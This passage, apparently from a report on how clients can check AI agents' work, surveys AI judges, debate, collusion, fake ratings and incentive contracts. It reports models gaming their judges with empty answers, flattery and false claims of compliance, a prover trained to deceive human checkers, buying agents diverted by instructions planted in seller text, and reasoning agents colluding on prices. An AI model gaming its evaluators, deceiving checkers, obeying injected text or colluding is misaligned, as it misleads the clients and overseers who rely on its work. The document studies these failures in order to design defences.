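For the owner's 600-dollar job, a shift of 10 percentage points could wipe out as much as 120 dollars of the reward for honesty, and a shift of 27 points, like GPT-4o's, as much as 324 dollars. Paying more doesn't help, because it increases the rewards for honesty and manipulation in the same proportion. This is a worst-case result, and it assumes that someone has already designed a payment scheme that rewards honesty. But it supports the simple precaution of having the judge grade the workbook without seeing the agent's report on it.

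### Rubrics as training rewards

Developers also use AI judges to train models. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), an AI judge scores each answer against a rubric written for that question, and the weighted share of criteria met becomes the reward. This makes reinforcement learning possible where there is no answer key, as in medical advice. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, models trained this way scored up to about 30 percent higher, in relative terms, than models trained on a single overall score from a judge. But HealthBench also uses rubrics and an AI judge, so part of the gain may come from learning what that kind of grader scores highly.

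Training a model against a judge also exposes the judge's weaknesses. Zhao and colleagues discovered the empty answers when one of their training runs collapsed. The model's responses had shrunk to stock opening phrases of fewer than 30 tokens, and the judge, Qwen2.5 72B, kept rewarding them. In the table above, that judge accepted one such phrase 67 percent of the time. If honest answers pass only 40 percent of the time, the odds of an empty answer grow by a factor of about 1.7 in each round, according to the formula in section 5 for the spread of shortcuts. Empty answers that start at 1 percent of attempts would then make up 64 percent after ten rounds.

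A detailed rubric is harder to satisfy with an empty answer, but a model can still learn to influence the judge. Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, report that their model began to open its answers with flattery and to praise its own work. They added a rubric that penalised both, but developers can only penalise tricks they notice. *Gaming the Judge* cites another case, in which answers earned rewards by stating that all the instructions had been followed.

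When Wang and colleagues trained a smartphone agent on the verdicts of different judges, the judges that scored higher on the team's benchmark generally produced better agents. The team also compared how well 30 judges ranked agents. A judge's overall accuracy correlated strongly with how well it ranked them (0.89), but the share of its passes that were correct did not correlate at all (0.00). A very strict judge may seldom pass a failed run and still rank agents badly, because it rejects so many successful ones.

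### When an AI system does the buying

An AI system that buys on a client's behalf has to judge sellers' claims before any work exists. To study this, Bansal, Hua and colleagues built a simulated market at Microsoft, described in *Magentic Marketplace* (2025). Each customer's agent receives a request, such as one for a particular dish from a restaurant with outdoor seating. It then searches for businesses, asks their agents about prices and facilities, receives offers and pays for one. The customers are invented, as are the businesses, which are either restaurants or contractors. The larger version of the market has 100 customers and 300 businesses.

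A purchase counts as a success only if it includes everything the customer asked for. The customer then gains the value of the order, set at twice its average price, minus the price paid. If a meal costs 12 dollars on average and the agent finds it for 10, the customer gains 14 dollars. If the customer asked for outdoor seating and the restaurant has none, the customer loses the 10 dollars.

When Bansal and colleagues gave the buying agents the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. When the agents had to search for themselves, they made worse choices from longer lists of results. Going from 3 results to 100 reduced customers' total gains by 4.3 percent with GPT-4o, 44 percent with GPT-5 (set to reason as little as possible) and 65.4 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many were available.

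All the models also favored the first offer they received, accepting it in 60 to 100 percent of cases. The paper describes this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for the fastest seller, but the advantage was only 4.5-fold in the mildest case, where GPT-4.1 hired contractors and accepted the first offer 60 percent of the time and the third 13.3 percent. Taking the first of several equally good offers doesn't harm the customer, but if speed decides who gets the job, sellers have more reason to answer quickly than to improve their offers. A marketplace could probably reduce the bias by holding all offers until a deadline and then showing them together.

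In another experiment, one business described itself dishonestly. It might claim awards or popularity it didn't have, spread scare stories about its rivals, or include text disguised as instructions to the buying agent. These tactics had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted them, though the most aggressive false instructions had some effect on Gemini. With GPT-4o and two small open models, false instructions often diverted every payment to the dishonest business. Ordinary sales tricks such as fake awards also worked on these models.

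These are 2025 models, so the exact figures are out of date. The market also has no reviews or repeat customers, which would give sellers some reason to be honest. The buying agents choose among sellers' promises, and a program checks afterwards whether the purchase fitted the request, so the study doesn't show how well such an agent would judge a finished workbook.

### Why an opponent can help a weak judge

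Buyers and judges are easiest to mislead when they hear only from the party that wants their approval. In *debate*, two AI systems argue for opposing answers in front of a judge who knows less than they do. Researchers usually compare it with *consultancy*, in which a single system argues for an answer that is wrong half the time.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested debate on questions about long passages from QuALITY, the dataset that Wen and colleagues used. The judges couldn't read the passage, but the debaters could read it and quote from it, and a program marked which quotations were genuine. After a debate, AI judges answered 76 percent of questions correctly and human judges 88 percent, compared with 48 and 60 percent without any help. When Khan and colleagues made the debaters more persuasive, the judges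 became more accurate.

This seems to contradict the evidence that persuasive systems mislead human evaluators. A simple model with invented numbers shows how both can be true. Suppose the force of an argument is the speaker's skill multiplied by 1.2 if the answer is right and by 1.0 if it is wrong, because it is somewhat easier to argue for the truth. In a debate, the judge picks the right answer with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ), where *d* is the force of the right argument minus the force of the wrong one. When only one side speaks, the judge compares its argument with a fixed amount of doubt, here 3.

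| Skill of each speaker | Debate: judge picks the right answer | One side alone: judge accepts a right answer | One side alone: judge accepts a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 14% | 12% |
| 5 | 73% | 95% | 88% |
| 10 | 88% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

In a debate, the truth's advantage grows as both sides become more skilled. When one side speaks alone, greater skill overcomes the judge's doubts about right and wrong answers alike, until the judge accepts everything. But for debate to work, the two sides must be equally skilled. If the side with the wrong answer has a skill of 10 and the other has 5, the judge picks the right answer only 2 percent of the time. Debate also fails if the judge can't follow the arguments well enough for the truth to have an advantage.

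Arnesen, Rein and Michael tested this difference in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024). After they trained models to win debates, judges became about 4 percentage points more accurate. Training a model to persuade a judge without an opponent brought no such improvement.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) covered more kinds of task, including mathematics, programming and logic, in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. AI judges did better after debate than after consultancy on every task. But they did clearly better after debate than when answering alone only if the debaters had information the judge lacked, as with the QuALITY passages. On other tasks the results were mixed. Stronger debaters made judges more accurate, but by less than in the study by Khan and colleagues.

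Debate works best in situations like the owner's, where the agent has seen files that he hasn't read. He could hire a second agent to argue against accepting the forecast. If the second agent points to the invoice for last March's one-off order, he can check it in a minute, and the first agent can reply if the objection is mistaken. He only has to recognise which side's evidence is sound, which he can do without understanding forecasting.

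Finished work is still harder to debate than a question with two possible answers, since a workbook may contain ten faults or none. In a long piece of work, a debater may also suspect a mistake but be unable to locate it. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) address this problem in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, but their solution is theoretical and depends on assumptions about the kind of argument involved.

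### Training agents to be checkable

Another approach is to train a model to write solutions that a weaker system can check. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI tried this with primary-school mathematics problems. A strong model, the prover, writes solutions, and a much smaller one, the verifier, learns to predict whether they are correct. The prover earns a reward for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in its "helpful" role and wrong ones in its "sneaky" role. The verifier then trains on the new solutions from both roles, and the cycle repeats.

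Over successive rounds, the verifier became harder to fool. People working under a time limit also became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions, although nobody had trained the model on their reactions. The sneaky prover's solutions became harder for them to judge, so the method also produces a model that is good at deceiving people. A developer would have to keep that model out of use.

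Training a model only for correct answers made its solutions harder to follow. OpenAI reported that people with limited time made nearly twice as many errors when checking solutions from a model heavily trained this way as when checking those from a less heavily trained one. Training the model to write solutions that are easy to check avoided much of this problem, but accuracy improved less.

Like the models of Wen and colleagues, the helpful prover learned to be convincing, but it received no reward for convincing the verifier of a wrong answer. Withholding that reward requires knowing the correct answers during training. A developer could train an agent this way on past sales, where the results are known, and hope that it lays out next year's forecast just as clearly.

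## Can agents, evaluators and clients collude?

An evaluator who notices a defect may still have a reason not to report it. *Collusion* is cooperation between parties to an evaluation at the expense of whoever relies on the verdict. For example, an agent might pay an evaluator to pass bad work, or a client and an evaluator might agree to reject good work so the client doesn't have to pay.

### What an honest report has to be worth

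The standard model of collusion comes from the economist Jean Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986). A principal owns the business, an agent does the work, and a supervisor sometimes obtains proof of something the agent would like to hide. The supervisor can report this proof or suppress it, but can't forge it. The agent can therefore bribe the supervisor to suppress it. To prevent this, the principal has to make reporting the proof worth at least as much to the supervisor as the largest bribe the agent would offer.

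Suppose the owner of the wholesale business hires an accountant to check the 600-dollar forecast, and she finds that the agent made up some sales figures. The agent's operator loses 600 dollars if she reports this, so it would pay her up to 600 dollars to stay silent. Suppose also that a bribe has a 10 percent chance of coming to light, and that she would then lose 2,000 dollars in fines and future business. Her expected loss from taking the bribe is 200 dollars. She does better by being honest if:

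bonus for a proven defect + expected loss from taking a bribe > agent's gain from acceptance

The bonus must therefore exceed 400 dollars. If 20 of every 100 forecasts are defective, a bonus of that size costs the owner about 80 dollars per job on average, which he can cover from the payments he saves by refusing bad work.

The bonus is safe only because the accountant can't forge the proof. If she points to a made-up figure, the owner can check it against his ledger. But she can call a report unconvincing without any proof, so a bonus for every refusal would give her a reason to refuse sound work.

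Tirole also assumes that the supervisor and the agent can hold each other to a secret deal. People often can't, because courts won't enforce a bribe. A *smart contract*, a program on a blockchain that pays out automatically when its conditions are met, could enforce some of these deals.

The company that runs an AI judge may be open to bribes, even though the judge itself has no use for them. The company chooses the model, writes its instructions and may depend on the agent's developer for business. The effect of such dependence on human evaluators is well documented. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment in Gujarat, India, where factories chose and paid their own pollution auditors. These auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For some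 factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories reduced their pollution. Because the researchers made these changes together, the experiment doesn't show how much each one contributed.

### When the client and the evaluator work together

An outside evaluator can stop a client from refusing good work and using it anyway, but only if the client has no influence over the evaluator. Suppose a business owner would save 600 dollars by refusing a forecast. He could pay the accountant who evaluates it up to that amount to reject it falsely. If he also decides whether she gets her next job, she may favour him without being bribed or asked.

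Tirole's solution doesn't work here, because the principal who sets the supervisor's rewards is now one of the colluders. Someone else has to set those rewards, such as the marketplace where client and agent met, or the two sides have to choose the evaluator together. This argument is theoretical, and the available data on collusion in agent markets mostly concern ratings.

### Ratings from friendly and false clients

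Clients can leave misleading ratings without colluding with anyone. *Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2022) studied an online labour market where the average rating rose from under 4 stars out of 5 in 2007 to more than 4.8 in 2016. Better work explains only part of this rise. Clients' private ratings didn't rise in the same way, but they began to climb once the platform published averages of them. The researchers attribute the inflation to clients not wanting to harm a freelancer's prospects. As the average rises, a four-star rating does more harm, so fewer clients are willing to give one.

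Sellers also fake reviews. *Promotional Reviews* (Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier, 2014) compared hotel reviews on TripAdvisor, where anyone could post, with those on Expedia, where only customers who had booked could. Hotels whose neighbours had more to gain from fake reviews received more negative reviews on TripAdvisor than on Expedia. Requiring a purchase makes faking more expensive but doesn't prevent it entirely. *The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2022) followed Amazon sellers who recruited reviewers on Facebook and refunded their purchases.

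A bad rating also does little harm to an agent that can return under a new name. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001), Friedman and Resnick show that when people can freely take new identities, a community has to distrust every newcomer to some degree, including honest ones. A developer can create a thousand agents in an afternoon, so this problem is more serious for agents than for freelancers.

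ERC-8004 is a standard for public registries of agents in which identities and ratings are both cheap to create. It defines separate registries for identities, ratings and independent checks, and it went live on the Ethereum blockchain in January 2026. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines the identities and ratings on three blockchains up to 13 May.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
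|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Ratings with no declared evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as possibly coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing flagged ones | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of leaving a rating | 5.5 cents | 0.42 cents | 0.27 cents |

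The rating registry prevents an agent's registered owner from rating it, but the owner can rate it from a new account. An agent with four ratings that average 80 out of 100 needs four false ratings of 100 to reach an average of 90, which costs 22 cents on Ethereum or about one cent on Base. The median agent needs only one false rating. The registry also accepts almost any number as a rating. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would bring that average to zero.

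Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers whose accounts had received their first money from the same source. Unrelated people can also share a source, for example by withdrawing money from the same exchange, so the flag suggests coordination but doesn't prove it. The largest groups also moved from agent to agent leaving similar scores with the same labels, which supports the suspicion.

It is less clear that anyone was buying praise. Among agents with both flagged and unflagged ratings, the flagged ratings raised scores by a median of 11 points on Ethereum but lowered them by a median of 9 on BNB Smart Chain. The amounts at stake were also small, since the median agent with traceable payments on Base had received 70 cents in total. The study shows that the scores are easy to manipulate, but it doesn't measure whether manipulation won anyone work. The registry has since grown. ASPERN, a data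 site that publishes its own counts, put registrations at 941,317 in October 2026 but could read a description for only 22 percent of them.

The researchers recommend that every rating refer to a real payment or task, that a median replace the average, and that the registry limit the influence of any group of accounts funded by the same source. Requiring a payment would make false ratings more expensive, but an owner who hires his own agent gets the money back, minus fees.

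*AgentValve* (2026) proposes limiting how much trust can flow into a group from outside it. If honest clients are willing to risk a total of 500 dollars on a group of agents, splitting the group into a thousand identities doesn't increase that total. This limits the damage from false identities but doesn't show which agents do good work.

### Do AI judges favour their own work?

Evaluators can produce the same bad verdicts as a conspiracy without any deal or intention to cheat. This can happen when an AI judge grades its own model's work. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) define *self-preference* as a model scoring its own output higher than other output that people consider equally good. When they trained models to recognise their own writing, self-preference grew in proportion to this ability. In a post with the same title,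 they report that swapping the labels on two news summaries reversed the preferences of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5.

Later studies disagree about how much of this is favouritism. A judge that prefers its own wrong answer may be unable to tell that it is wrong. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with a wrong answer from another model. Across reproductions of four well-known studies, the judge's uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6 percent of the measured self-preference, and half of the reported effects were no longer statistically significant. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found no significant self-preference in blind grading after controlling for quality and each judge's severity, but labelling work as the judge's own or as another model's shifted the scores.

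*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that models acting as judges favour their own output even when they grade one criterion at a time. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges ranked the same answer. Judges also favoured answers from other models in their family by about the same amount. Revealing the models' names reduced the bias by only about 8 percent, so hiding them is not much of a defence.

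These results are easier to reconcile if the judge and the author tend to make the same mistakes. A model that wrongly classifies a drug as safe will accept that claim from anyone, but the claim will appear most often in its own answers. Comparing the model's ranking with those of outside judges picks up this effect, while replacing its wrong answer with another model's wrong answer removes much of it. Whatever the cause, the model passes its own mistakes and the harm to a client is similar, so it seems sensible not to use a judge from the agent's own model family.

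### Shared mistakes across different models

Judges from different developers may still make correlated mistakes. Suppose three judges are each wrong 20 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong in 10.4 percent of cases (9.6 percent where exactly two are wrong and 0.8 percent where all three are). If their errors are identical, the majority is wrong 20 percent of the time, the same as a single judge. The middle column below assumes that all three give the same verdict for the same reason 56 percent of the time and judge independently otherwise, which gives their errors a correlation of 0.56.

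| | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.56 | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority wrong | 10.4% | 15.8% | 20% |
| All three wrong | 0.8% | 11.6% | 20% |

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better response in each of 400 pairs. The judges were right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

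A standard formula converts the average correlation between errors, ρ, into an equivalent number of independent judges:

effective judges = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

By this formula, three judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.56 are equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. However many judges the client adds, the equivalent number can't exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation. The main panel used by Hossain and colleagues had ten judges, made by giving each of five small open models two sets of instructions. The judges' errors had a correlation of 0.21, so the panel was equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges.

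*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found a similar loss with nine models from seven families. The judges decided, for example, whether one sentence follows from another, and an answer counted as correct if it matched the majority answer of 100 people. The panel was equivalent to between 2.2 and 2.5 independent judges on the three main datasets. On one of these, all nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, but independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When the judges were unanimous, they were right 90.9 percent of the time.

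Part of this may reflect the questions. When a hundred people disagree about what a sentence implies, nine models that side with the minority may share a reasonable interpretation rather than a defect. Still, the best single judge roughly matched or beat the full panel on all three datasets. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 combinations of models and instructions to check product data for online shops, found that its panel was worth only 2.6 votes but still beat every individual judge. Errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so a different model added more than new instructions did.

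Mixing strong and weak judges gives more independent evidence, but the weak ones make more mistakes. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, the errors of leading models and small open models had a correlation of only 0.07. Adding five small judges to six leading ones doubled the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed panel's majority was right on 91.5 percent of the 400 pairs, compared with 93.3 percent for the three strong judges alone. On a second dataset, about safety, the mixed panel did better.

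Shared errors can also mislead a client who is comparing two agents. If ten judges each compare the agents' work on the same 100 jobs, treating their 1,000 votes as independent can make a chance difference look real. In one set of simulated comparisons, this method found a statistically significant winner 79 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for a test based on the jobs.

None of these panels judged finished client work, such as a forecast workbook. A client can measure the problem on his own work by giving the panel deliverables whose quality he already knows and counting how often the judges miss the same defect.

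### Paying evaluators to check and to agree

When defects are rare, looking for them may not be worth an evaluator's time. Luu, Teutsch and colleagues (2015) named this the *verifier's dilemma* in *Demystifying Incentives in the Consensus Computer*, a paper about blockchains. Suppose a careful check takes 40 dollars' worth of the accountant's time and she earns 400 dollars for each proven defect. Checking pays if more than 10 percent of forecasts are defective. If better agents reduce the defect rate to 2 percent, a 40-dollar check earns her 8 dollars on average, so she does better by accepting everything unread. The agents then have less reason to be careful.

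The client could plant defects that only he knows about. With 10 planted defects and about 2 real ones in every 100 forecasts, a check earns the evaluator 48 dollars on average. Teutsch and Reitwießner (2017) built this idea into Truebit, a proposed system for verifying computations, in *A Scalable Verification Solution for Blockchains*. Planting defects works only if the evaluator can't tell them from real ones.

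Paying evaluators for matching the majority can make the dilemma worse. If 2 percent of forecasts are defective, a panel member who accepts every forecast without reading it will match an honest majority 98 percent of the time. The scheme also rewards shared mistakes. If most of the panel runs the same model and it misses a defect, a member whose different model finds the defect loses money, so the safest choice is to switch to the popular model.

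Vitalik Buterin, a founder of Ethereum, described a way to bribe such a panel in *The P + epsilon Attack* (2015). Suppose 11 jurors each earn 20 dollars (*P*) for voting with the majority and nothing otherwise. The forecast is defective, so honest jurors would reject it. The agent's operator publicly promises to pay 21 dollars (*P* plus a small amount, epsilon) to anyone who votes to accept, but only if the majority rejects.

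| | If the majority rejects | If the majority accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Juror votes to reject | 20 dollars | Nothing |
| Juror votes to accept | 21 dollars, from the briber | 20 dollars |

A juror who cares only about money now does better by voting to accept, whatever the others do. If all 11 reason this way, the forecast passes and the operator pays no bribes. The operator needs only 105 dollars in reserve, because at most five jurors can vote to accept and still lose. A smart contract can make the promise credible.

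The attack is a game theory argument, not a record of a real bribe. Jurors who value honesty can resist it. If an honest vote is worth 5 dollars to each juror, rejecting is again the better choice for anyone who expects the others to reject, though the operator can respond by raising its offer. An appeal to a larger panel also makes the attack more expensive, provided the operator can't make the same promise to the new jurors.

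AI evaluators might also learn to coordinate without any bribe or message. In *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), agents based on DeepSeek-R1 set prices for competing firms in a simulated market. They tended to settle on prices above the competitive level, even when instructed not to collude. The researchers could also steer the agents' reasoning toward collusion or competition without another model detecting the difference in the text. The study concerns prices in a simulation, so it doesn't show that AI judges would coordinate their verdicts.

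### Escrow, bonds and disputes

Under *escrow*, the client pays in advance but the agent gets the money only when the work passes, as in ERC-8183. This protects the agent from a client who takes the work and disappears. ASPERN counts 29,784 escrows between agents on the Cardano blockchain since June 2025, 164 of them still open, but these figures don't show how many verdicts were fair. A developer in an online discussion of *ERC-8004* describes an escrow that would pay out once an independent check succeeds. That design needs the registry of independent checks. Xiong and colleagues found that this registry had not been deployed on any of the three blockchains by May 2026.

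A *bond* is a deposit that the agent loses if the work fails. Suppose an agent can save 300 dollars by working carelessly, but 25 percent of the time the owner would catch it and the agent would lose a 600-dollar payment. The expected loss is 150 dollars, so carelessness is profitable. Adding a bond of more than 600 dollars makes it unprofitable, because the expected loss then exceeds the 300 dollars saved. But bonds exclude honest newcomers who can't afford them.

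Bonds also raise the value of a corrupt verdict. With a 600-dollar bond, the agent's operator loses 1,200 dollars if the accountant refuses the work, so the accountant's bonus for honesty has to exceed 1,000 dollars instead of 400. If the forfeited bond goes to the owner, a false refusal is also worth 1,200 dollars to him. Destroying the money or paying it into a common fund would be safer.

A *dispute window* is a fixed period for challenging the work, as in the proposal by Tomašev and colleagues. The challenger may have to put down a deposit to discourage frivolous complaints. If the owner would recover 600 dollars by winning and forfeit a 100-dollar deposit by losing, a challenge is worthwhile when his chance of winning is above 14 percent. A 300-dollar deposit raises that threshold to 33 percent. The window doesn't help him if he discovers the defect after it closes, which is a serious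 weakness when the work is a forecast of next year's sales.

An *adjudication panel* then settles the dispute. Choosing its members at random from a large pool, after the dispute has begun, makes it harder to bribe them in advance. Random selection doesn't protect against mistakes that all the members share, and a panel whose members earn money for agreeing is still vulnerable to the attack that Buterin described.

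### Signed statements and outside evidence

An agent that takes on a job may hire other agents for parts of it, and the client may never learn who they are. One proposed remedy is a chain of *attestations*, or signed statements. An agent that cleans the sales data signs a statement of what it received and what it changed. The forecasting agent checks that work, then signs a statement of what it checked and what it added. If the forecast turns out to contain made-up figures, the owner can trace who vouched for them.

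A signature proves who made a statement and that nobody has altered it since, but the statement may still be false. Xie (2026), in *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents*, uses a theoretical model of automated trade to argue that evidence reduces suspicion only about the claim it covers. One attestation might show that the agent had permission to use the owner's records, another that it used only those records, and a third that it ran the agreed program, but none of them shows that the forecast is sensible. Xie's benchmark multiplies the coverage of the attestations a buyer needs, so if the buyer needs all three and each covers 90 percent of what it should, the total coverage is 73 percent.

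Agents in a chain can also sign off on work without checking it. Tomašev and colleagues warn that as chains get longer, each agent may pass instructions along as an "unthinking router", so a small misunderstanding at the start can spread. Errors in the finished work could spread the same way if each agent relies on the previous signature. A chain of ten signatures may then include only one real check, or none if the agents share an owner.

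Della Penna argues that an agent's own report shouldn't decide its pay, so the evidence has to come from elsewhere. In his main example, a client wants to move a computer system and several providers offer plans. A program turns each offer into a record of its claims, sources and forecasts, and the client can use all these records to choose a provider. A separate record then determines the payment, based on sources such as logs of what the software did, hidden tests, the client's acceptance or later audits. In the owner's case, the agent's account of its method could help him decide how much stock to buy, while the ledger comparison and the accountant's findings would decide whether the agent gets paid.

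The evidence can also come from other agents' reports, which is useful when nobody knows the right answer yet. Suppose 20 advisers all know roughly the same facts, and the client pays each one according to how well its report matches a conclusion drawn from all the reports. Each report has little effect on the conclusion, and Della Penna proves that under his assumptions the reward for honesty shrinks rapidly as more advisers join. Comparing each adviser's report with a conclusion drawn only from the other reports prevents this decline.

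The proposal is mathematical and hasn't been tested on a real market. Della Penna also says that it doesn't solve collusion. If the same company runs all 20 advisers, the other 19 reports aren't really outside evidence, and neither is an audit by an accountant whom the agent's operator has paid.

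## How should client judgement and objective checks be combined?

Every check described so far misses something, so a client with much at stake will want to use several. The choice of checks also affects the work, because an agent's operator focuses its effort on what the client checks. Economists studied this problem with employees and contractors long before clients began hiring AI agents.

### Strong rewards for part of a job

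Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, discuss schools that pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. The teachers may spend more time on the basic skills in the test and less on creative thinking and writing. Their attention is limited, so a reward for one part of the job means they give up more pay for every hour they spend on the other parts.

Suppose the wholesale business owner offers a 200-dollar bonus if the forecasting method comes within 3 percent of actual sales, and the operator has budgeted ten hours of computing for the job. An hour spent tuning the method raises the chance of a bonus by 4 percentage points, which adds 8 dollars to the operator's expected pay. Using that hour instead to find out which past orders were exceptional adds nothing, even if the owner would value it more. With a flat fee, the operator would have no financial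 reason to prefer tuning.

Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that a flat fee can be the best contract even when part of the work is easy to measure. In their example of home remodelling, a homeowner can easily tell whether a builder finished on time, but has no good measure of his attention to detail or the quality of his advice. In their model, the homeowner should pay a flat fee with no bonus for punctuality. The result requires that the builder can switch time freely between finishing on time and taking care, that the job is worthless without some care, and that he will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus.

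Contracts for commercial buildings often reward punctuality. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest this is because commercial construction is more standardised, so buyers can specify and monitor quality. Similarly, if the owner has an accountant review the assumptions, he can safely tie more money to the accuracy test. Rewarding the test result is also safer when the work that improves it also improves the assumptions, as cleaning the sales data does.

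The owner can't rely on a flat fee, because an operator he doesn't know may save money by doing very little. A flat reward is even less useful to developers who train agents, because a model learns nothing from a reward that never varies. Both need a way to reward the parts of the job that the test doesn't measure.

### When can a client promise to judge fairly?

One way is to add a reward based on someone's opinion to one based on an objective measure. *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 1994) analyses when this works. An earlier version of the paper describes how Sears paid its car repair mechanics according to the profit on the repairs that customers authorised. The mechanics misled customers into paying for unnecessary repairs, and Sears abandoned the scheme in 1992. Lincoln Electric, which makes welding equipment, paid its workers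 by the piece, but in a typical year half of their pay came from a bonus based on managers' opinions of qualities such as cooperation and dependability.

In their model, a worker's effort affects both her real contribution and an objective measure of it. Effort raises the measure a great deal on some days and hardly at all on others, and she knows in advance which kind of day it is. If the employer uses only the objective measure, the best bonus is a fraction 1/(1 + *v*) of the value of good work, where *v* is the variance in how strongly effort affects the measure, with the average effect set to 1. If effort has twice its average effect on half the days and none on the others, *v* is 1 and the bonus should be half the value of good work. A larger bonus would make her work too hard on the days when effort raises the measure.

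A bonus based on the employer's opinion can reward effort that the objective measure misses. But no court can enforce it, so the worker has to trust the employer to pay. An employer who breaks the promise saves the bonus today but loses the future benefits of being trusted.

Suppose the owner promises a 200-dollar bonus for forecasts he considers unusually good. He expects to order about ten more forecasts, though he doesn't know which will be the last. If he breaks his promise, agents will work for him only on terms that depend on tests. The table gives his profit per job in four invented cases, ignoring interest.

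| | Profit with tests and bonus | Profit with tests alone | Loss over ten jobs if he breaks the promise | Will he pay the 200 dollars? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor tests | 150 | 100 | 500 | Yes |
| Good tests | 155 | 140 | 150 | No |
| Tests too poor to use alone | 15 | 0 (no deal) | 150 | No |
| Slightly better, still too poor to use alone | 25 | 0 (no deal) | 250 | Yes |

In the first two rows, better tests undermine the promise because the owner can manage nearly as well without anyone's trust. In the last two, better tests support it because they make the relationship more valuable while the alternative is still no deal. Baker and colleagues prove that both effects are possible. A good enough objective measure can rule out every bonus based on opinion, but in some cases the two kinds of reward are profitable only in combination.

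They also consider an employer who decides afterwards how much weight to give an objective result. This would help with the flat forecast in section 6, which failed the accuracy test mainly because of one exceptional order. The owner could see this and waive the failure. But he could also find an excuse to ignore a pass, so this power again depends on trust.

### What disagreement costs

Baker and colleagues assume that employer and worker see the same quality, so the worker knows when the employer has cheated her. MacLeod (2003), in *Optimal contracting with subjective evaluation*, studies the harder case, where each side has its own opinion. If the client saves money by calling the work bad, an honest bad rating looks the same as a dishonest one. Lang (2023) quotes MacLeod's conclusion that no contract can get the client to reveal its true opinion if every dollar the client pays goes to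 the agent, so some money has to go to a third party or be wasted.

Suppose the owner always pays 600 dollars, but the money goes to charity when he refuses the work. He then gains nothing by refusing sound work. If he judges as accurately as the evaluator in section 1, he will refuse 23 of 100 forecasts and send 13,800 dollars to charity, an average of 138 dollars per job.

MacLeod and Tan (2016), in *Optimal Contracting with Subjective Evaluation*, analyse contracts that also use the agent's opinion. In one type, the agent's pay depends only on the client's verdict, and the agent's own information is used to punish a client who lies. For example, the owner might keep his money if the agent accepts a refusal but pay 650 dollars to charity if the agent stands by its work. The penalty has to exceed 600 dollars because some of the work that looks sound to the owner is defective, and an honest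 agent wouldn't defend it. If the agent knows which work is sound and says so honestly, the owner pays the penalty only on the 8 sound forecasts that he refuses by mistake, for a total of 5,200 dollars, or 52 dollars per job.

The owner pays the penalty only when the two sides disagree, and the cost rises with the amount of money that depends on the verdict. MacLeod finds that the best contract reduces this cost by making the gap in pay between good and bad work smaller than it would be with a verifiable measure.

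An overconfident agent makes the arrangement more expensive. *Subjective Evaluation Contracts for Overconfident Workers* (2022) models workers who trust their own assessments too much, and an AI agent may do the same. If the agent defended all 23 refused forecasts, the owner would pay 14,950 dollars.

It also matters who can judge the work better. Chen, Chen and Ho (2016), in *Optimal Contracting with Subjective Evaluation Revisited*, show that a risk-averse agent's pay should depend only on the client's information if that information is more precise than the agent's. The owner may be the better judge of a logo, but the agent probably knows more about whether its forecasting method is sound. MacLeod and Tan find that contracts are much harder to design for experts such as doctors and financial advisers, where the seller's information comes first.

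These results come from models that make strong assumptions and describe people who respond to money. In practice, they imply that a client should make less of the payment depend on an opinion than on a reliable measurement, and should get the opinion from someone who doesn't profit from a refusal.

### Splitting the job into checkable parts

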